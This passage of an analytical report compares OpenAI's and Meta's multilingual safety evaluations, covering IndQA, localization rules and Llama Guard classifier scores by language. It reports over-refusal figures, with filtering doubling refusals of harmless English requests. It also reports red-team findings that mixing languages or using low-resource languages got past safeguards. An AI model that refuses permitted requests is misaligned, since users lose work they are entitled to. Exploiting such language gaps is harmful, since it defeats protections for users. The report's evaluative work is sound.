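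OpenAI states twice that this test does not directly assess classification. MMLU offers four clearly written options, while a classifier has to deal with slang, misspellings and posts that mix languages. A model could answer biology questions well in Bengali and still miss a Bengali slur. The Yoruba score is at most a warning that the classifier may struggle in Yoruba. To find out, a developer would need to measure its recall and false positive rate on Yoruba posts labelled by native speakers. The same applies to any safety classifier, including Meta's Llama Guard.

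### IndQA: questions written in India

Five days later, OpenAI itself criticised this kind of test in *Introducing IndQA* (2025). The company describes the translated MMLU as saturated, meaning the best models all score too highly for the test to separate them. It adds that existing multilingual benchmarks rely mostly on translation or multiple choice and miss context, culture and history. The Frontier Model Forum later gave a similar warning about translated safety tests.

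IndQA is OpenAI's alternative for India. The company chose India partly because it is ChatGPT's second-largest market. The benchmark has 2,278 questions in 12 languages: English, Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English) and ten of India's 22 official languages. The questions cover ten subjects, including food, sport, law and religion. 261 Indian experts, among them a Telugu screenwriter and a Kannada dictionary editor, wrote and reviewed the questions in the original languages.

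For each question, experts also wrote an ideal answer and a weighted list of criteria for what a good answer should include or avoid. A model-based grader decides which criteria an answer meets. If three criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points, an answer that meets the first and last scores 7 out of 10. Local experts set the standard, but the score still depends on how well the grader handles the language, such as Odia.

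OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models had failed, using GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5. This leaves room for improvement, but it distorts comparisons between models. If two equally good models each fail a random half of the questions, and a developer keeps only those the first model failed, the first scores zero on the finished test and the second about 50%. OpenAI warns that the filtering could put its own models at a disadvantage against competitors' and confuse comparisons with GPT-5. It also warns against ranking languages, because each has different questions. OpenAI reports that its models have improved significantly over time but still have substantial room for improvement.

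IndQA measures cultural knowledge, not safety. A model could explain the history of caste accurately and still produce a caste stereotype when a user asks a flattering question about one group. The method would also suit a safety test, for which the same experts could write harmful requests that make sense only in Tamil Nadu or Punjab and harmless ones that a filter designed abroad might block.

### One standard or many

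OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) sets out how far its models may adapt to a country. The company says governments want AI that fits their countries, and it is testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum. Some limits apply wherever the models run. For example, OpenAI will not allow them to enable terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, or to undermine people's participation in civic life.

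In products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, localization may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a law forces it to leave something out, OpenAI must tell the user in each affected answer what kind of information is missing and why. ChatGPT must also identify anything added.

The best argument for a uniform standard is that some of OpenAI's customers are governments, which might want a national chatbot to leave out a massacre or a minority's grievances. A published rule gives OpenAI grounds to refuse. A uniform standard also means that students on both sides of a border should get the same account of a war.

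But whoever decides what counts as a balanced account has a cultural background of their own. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI accepts that its list of harms may favour some perspectives, and that people can use words such as "harmful" oppressively. It gives the example of a filter that passes a love story about a heterosexual couple but flags a similar one with queer characters. It concludes that developers should specify what content is unwanted and who finds it undesirable.

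That example also supports the other side. In some countries the local norm would be to flag the queer love story, so deferring to each culture would not remove the bias. The objection is therefore weak against the ban on enabling persecution, which people in any country have reason to want. It is stronger against the promise of balance, because historians in two countries can agree on every date in a border dispute and still disagree about which facts belong in a short answer.

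OpenAI's rule sets the kind of standard that Anthropic's constitution lacks. It would allow Claude's warmer tone in Hindi, but it would not allow Claude to leave out a factual problem with a business plan that it would mention to a Russian user. OpenAI gives no test results showing that its own models meet this standard. One way to check would be to ask ChatGPT the same factual questions in many languages and have local experts compare the answers. This would also address the question about language that OpenAI left open in 2023.

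### OpenAI's answers to the four questions

OpenAI has tested its models' knowledge in many languages, including several African and Indian ones that developers often neglect. For safety tests, the GPT-5 card mentions "multiple languages", and the GPT-4o card gives the number of languages OpenAI's testers speak.

The knowledge tests include both translated questions and questions written by native speakers. OpenAI does not describe how it produced its non-English safety prompts. It designs its newer safety sets to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, so some of those prompts may read more naturally than translations would.

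OpenAI has published how well GPT-4o answers science questions in Hausa, but not how often it refuses dangerous requests in that language. The only safety results it splits by language are for the voice classifier, and those group together every language other than English.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a varied set of voices and turned some of the testers' findings into new training data. It also called over-refusal in languages other than English an active area of improvement. None of these publications describes a change to OpenAI's harm categories or refusal training prompted by a failure in a particular language.

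## Meta: the multilingual safety classifier Llama Guard

Much of what Meta has published about safety in different languages concerns its downloadable safety classifier, Llama Guard. It began in December 2023 as an English tool, and since 2024 Meta has offered versions for eight languages.

### How Llama Guard classifies a conversation

Llama Guard is a language model built on Meta's Llama models. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe a prompt with four parts: a list of harm categories, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the model's answer, the conversation, and the required output format. The classifier then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories violated. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is safe, and the model suggests stealing one from a zoo, which is unsafe under "criminal planning".

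Developers can change the categories without retraining the classifier because the categories are part of the prompt. Inan and colleagues taught the classifier to apply whatever list it receives by deleting the violated categories from some training prompts and relabelling those examples as safe. Developers can also choose how high the probability it gives to "unsafe" must be before the system blocks anything.

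Meta wrote the six categories used in the first version of Llama Guard. Its red team labelled 13,997 prompts and answers, taking the prompts from a dataset Anthropic had released. The training data were in English, and Inan and colleagues did not guarantee the classifier's performance in other languages.

### Llama Guard 3 and its list of harms

Llama Guard 3, released in July 2024, supports English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. According to Meta's model card, *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the multilingual training data combine human and synthetic conversations. To reduce false positives, Meta added harmless multilingual prompts that models tend to refuse. The card doesn't give the amount of data for each language or the share that people wrote.

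Thirteen of Llama Guard's 14 harm categories come from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and Meta added one for the abuse of tools that run code. Meta hopes a shared list will become an industry standard. The list reaches beyond American concerns, and its hate category includes caste, for example. But a fixed definition can still fit one country's law better than another's.

The defamation category covers answers that are "both verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation". In countries where the law also punishes damaging statements that are true, or protects the memory of the dead, Llama Guard could label an illegal answer as safe. It could also label a lawful answer about prostitution as unsafe, because the list includes prostitution among sex-related crimes, although it is legal in countries such as Germany.

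A developer can rewrite either definition, but must then check that the classifier follows the new wording in the local language. Even with a perfect definition, the classifier would still have to determine whether a claim about, say, a Thai politician is false. Meta warns that detecting violations involving defamation, intellectual property and elections may require up-to-date factual knowledge, and recommends more complex systems where these harms matter most.

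### Meta's results for each language

The F1 scores and false positive rates in the table come from Meta's model card. The last two columns come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on Llama 3, and show how the largest Llama 3 model's results changed when Llama Guard 3 filtered both prompts and answers.

| Language | F1 score | False positive rate | Change in harmful answers | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
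|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.939 | 4.0% | −86% | +102% |
| French | 0.943 | 3.6% | −59% | +29% |
| German | 0.877 | 3.2% | −77% | +37% |
| Hindi | 0.871 | 5.0% | −71% | +62% |
| Italian | 0.873 | 3.8% | −48% | +29% |
| Portuguese | 0.860 | 6.0% | −65% | +39% |
| Spanish | 0.875 | 2.3% | −60% | +27% |
| Thai | 0.834 | 3.0% | −51% | +39% |

The English F1 score covers only answers, while the other languages' scores cover prompts and answers together. The latter are probably higher than they would be for answers alone, because outside English Llama Guard 3 catches unsafe prompts more often than unsafe answers. It caught 93.1% of unsafe answers in English and 80.5% in the other languages combined.

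Filtering removed most of the harmful answers in English but less than half in Italian. It also doubled refusals of harmless requests in English. These figures are relative to the unfiltered model, so they don't show how many harmful answers remained in each language.

Meta also says Llama Guard 3 has "much lower false positive rates". This is true in every language compared with GPT-4. Compared with Llama Guard 2, however, the rate rose from 1.2% to 3.6% in French, from 3.2% to 6.0% in Portuguese and from 0.1% to 2.3% in Spanish.

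In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta reports experiments showing that "safety knowledge in English does not readily transfer to other languages". Some languages benefited from training in other languages, while others needed more data of their own. Meta therefore collected safety data for each language, and kept adding harmful and borderline examples while it monitored harmful answers and false refusals.

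Meta's red team, which included specialists in particular national markets, found that mixing languages in one conversation easily produced more harmful output. Slang and cultural references could make a harmless prompt look harmful, or confuse the model so much that its answer was harmless. Prompts in low-resource languages could also get past the safeguards, but Meta thought the answers were too poor to be of much use to attackers. Models now write many of these languages better, so this is less reassuring than it was.

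The gap between languages also varies with model size. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes a 440-megabyte version of Llama Guard that runs on a phone. Its F1 score was 0.904 in English and 0.782 in Hindi, a gap of 0.12, compared with 0.07 for the full-size model. Fedorov and colleagues also tested the full-size model in Vietnamese and Indonesian, where it scored 0.890 and 0.915. It did better in both than in six of its seven supported languages other than English, so the official list is a poor guide to which languages it handles well.

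### Llama Guard 4

Meta released Llama Guard 4, which also handles images, in April 2025. The model card, reproduced on Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B* page, gives a recall of 69% and a false positive rate of 11% for English, compared with 43% and 3% for the seven other languages combined. Hugging Face's release post labels the rows the same way, but the copy hosted by NVIDIA is missing the labels, so readers can't tell which row is English.

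With 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe answers in each group, those rates would give:

| Result | English | Seven other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers flagged | 690 | 430 |
| Unsafe answers missed | 310 | 570 |
| Safe answers wrongly flagged | 110 | 30 |
| Safe answers passed | 890 | 970 |

Outside English, the classifier would miss more than half of the unsafe answers but raise fewer false alarms. This suggests that the threshold for flagging an answer is effectively higher in those languages, though the classifier may be no worse at telling safe answers from unsafe ones. If the scores of safe and unsafe answers follow bell curves of equal width, lowering the threshold until the false positive rate outside English reached 11% would raise recall to about 68%, almost the English figure. This is a rough estimate, but it shows why a developer should check the threshold in each language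 before rejecting the classifier.

The English and multilingual test sets may also differ in content, as Meta doesn't say whether their items match. Meta weighted each harm category equally for the English results but averaged over languages for the multilingual ones. The model card has no results for individual languages.

Meta's summary says Llama Guard 4 "matches or exceeds the overall performance" of Llama Guard 3. This is correct for F1 score, which rose by 8 points in English and did not change in the other languages. But recall rose by 4 points in English and fell by 2 in the other languages, so the gap between them grew from about 20 points to 26. The summary doesn't mention this wider gap, which readers have to calculate from the table. The changes also imply that Llama Guard 3 had an English recall of about 65% on this test, far below the 93.1% on its own card, so figures from the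 two cards aren't comparable.

For prompts that include images, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* advises writing the text in English, because Meta optimized the model for English text. Developers who use other languages must make sure that their products are "tested and completed safely and responsibly". Meta gave the same advice for the image version of Llama Guard 3. It therefore doesn't recommend prompts that pair a hateful picture with a Hindi caption, although it supports Hindi for text.

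### Tests by outside researchers

Independent researchers have found much lower scores than Meta did, but most of them were promoting their own classifiers. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, tested Llama Guard 3 in 17 languages. Its F1 score, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 68.0 for prompts and 65.7 for answers. Their own classifier, PolyGuard, scored 87.1 and 74.1. PolyGuard had an advantage because they translated its training data and the test from the same English dataset.

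Kumar and colleagues also used four other tests, which show the gap between languages more clearly. The table gives F1 scores for English and for other languages.

| Test | Llama Guard 3, English | Llama Guard 3, other | PolyGuard, English | PolyGuard, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 79.9 | 78.1 | 93.9 | 86.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 78.7 | 74.0 | 74.4 | 69.5 |
| RTP-LX | 48.5 | 44.9 | 91.3 | 83.2 |
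| XSafety | 60.8 | 25.7 | 72.1 | 35.3 |

PolyGuard scores higher on three of the four tests, but its gap between English and other languages is at least as large as Llama Guard's on all of them. A low score outside English therefore does not prove a language gap, since a classifier may also score low on the same test in English. The gap also varies widely by test, from under 2 points on MultiJail to 35 on XSafety.

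NVIDIA researchers Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) tested Llama Guard 3 and 4 in nine languages, including English. Their paper, *CultureGuard*, reports average F1 scores of 63.9 for Llama Guard 3, 57.8 for Llama Guard 4 and 84.2 for NVIDIA's own classifier. Llama Guard 4 scored lower than its predecessor on all eight tests, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's summary. NVIDIA has an interest in the result, but another company's model, IBM's Granite Guardian, scored between 74 and 79.

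Some of Llama Guard's shortfall may come from different definitions of harm. Meta does not include competitors in the Llama Guard 4 model card because classifiers trained on other policies are not directly comparable. The same problem is a reason for caution about competitors' tests of Llama Guard.

Joshi and colleagues also tried to adapt their training data to other cultures by having a language model replace names, festivals, food and other local references in the English examples before they were translated. This raised the average score slightly, from 81.7 with plain translation to 82.8. They acknowledge that some adaptations were superficial and that a fixed taxonomy may miss harms specific to one culture.

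Separate papers cover languages outside Meta's list. *PL-Guard* (2025) describes significant gaps in safety tools for Polish, and *CREST* (2025) warns that safeguards can block a request in a high-resource language but miss the same request in a low-resource one. *SEA-Guard* (2026), which covers eight languages used in Southeast Asia, says that machine-translated data often leave out local food, traditions and history. *CREST* and *SEA-Guard* also present classifiers that compete with Llama Guard.

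### Open release and who does the work

Inan and colleagues argue that when a moderation service is available only through a company's servers, users can't change its policy or retrain it. With a downloadable classifier, a Thai developer can rewrite the categories, train on Thai examples and measure the errors. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard similarly lets developers set their own policy. Open release also makes outside testing easier. Joshi and colleagues had to leave GPT-4o out of one comparison because its built-in safety filters blocked the test prompts.

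The objection is that this passes the work to the people least able to afford it. A small firm that wants to use Llama Guard in Bengali would have to pay for its own labelled examples and tests. Even in a supported language, it would have to repeat tests Meta has already run, because the test sets are internal. Openness doesn't resolve this objection, but Meta could resolve much of it by publishing Llama Guard 4's results for each language, which it must have calculated to produce the average.

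In its documentation, Meta calls Llama Guard 4 its latest safeguard model, but its newest safety reports concern Muse Spark, the closed model behind the Meta AI assistant. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes Muse Spark as a pivot away from the open Llama strategy. Outsiders can't retrain or inspect a closed model, so they depend more on what Meta reports.

Meta promised in April 2026 that its new safety reports would share "where our evaluations fell short, and how we closed those gaps". The first, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, has a section of about two pages on "Cultural and Pluralistic Alignment" among its tests of the model's values. Its summary scorecards compare Muse Spark with rival models by type of risk, not by language. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) has no section on language or culture. In it, Meta advises developers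 who build on the model to add safeguards that match their own policies, much as it advised users of Llama Guard.

### Meta and the four questions

Meta has published Llama Guard results for ten languages. Six of them, including English, originated in Europe. The other four are Hindi, Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian, and none of the ten is African.

For Llama 3's safety tests, native speakers wrote prompts in each language, and Meta sometimes added translations from English. Llama Guard 4's additional training data also include both kinds of prompt. Meta doesn't give the proportions, so it is unclear how much the tests or the training data rely on translation.

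Meta published results by language for Llama Guard 3, including its effect on harmful answers and false refusals. For Llama Guard 4, Meta published one multilingual average instead.

Meta is most specific about changes to training. It added safety data language by language when English training did not carry over to other languages, and it added harmless multilingual prompts when the classifier flagged too much harmless content. It has not described changing the harm categories in response to a cultural failure, and it leaves developers to adapt the definitions to local law.
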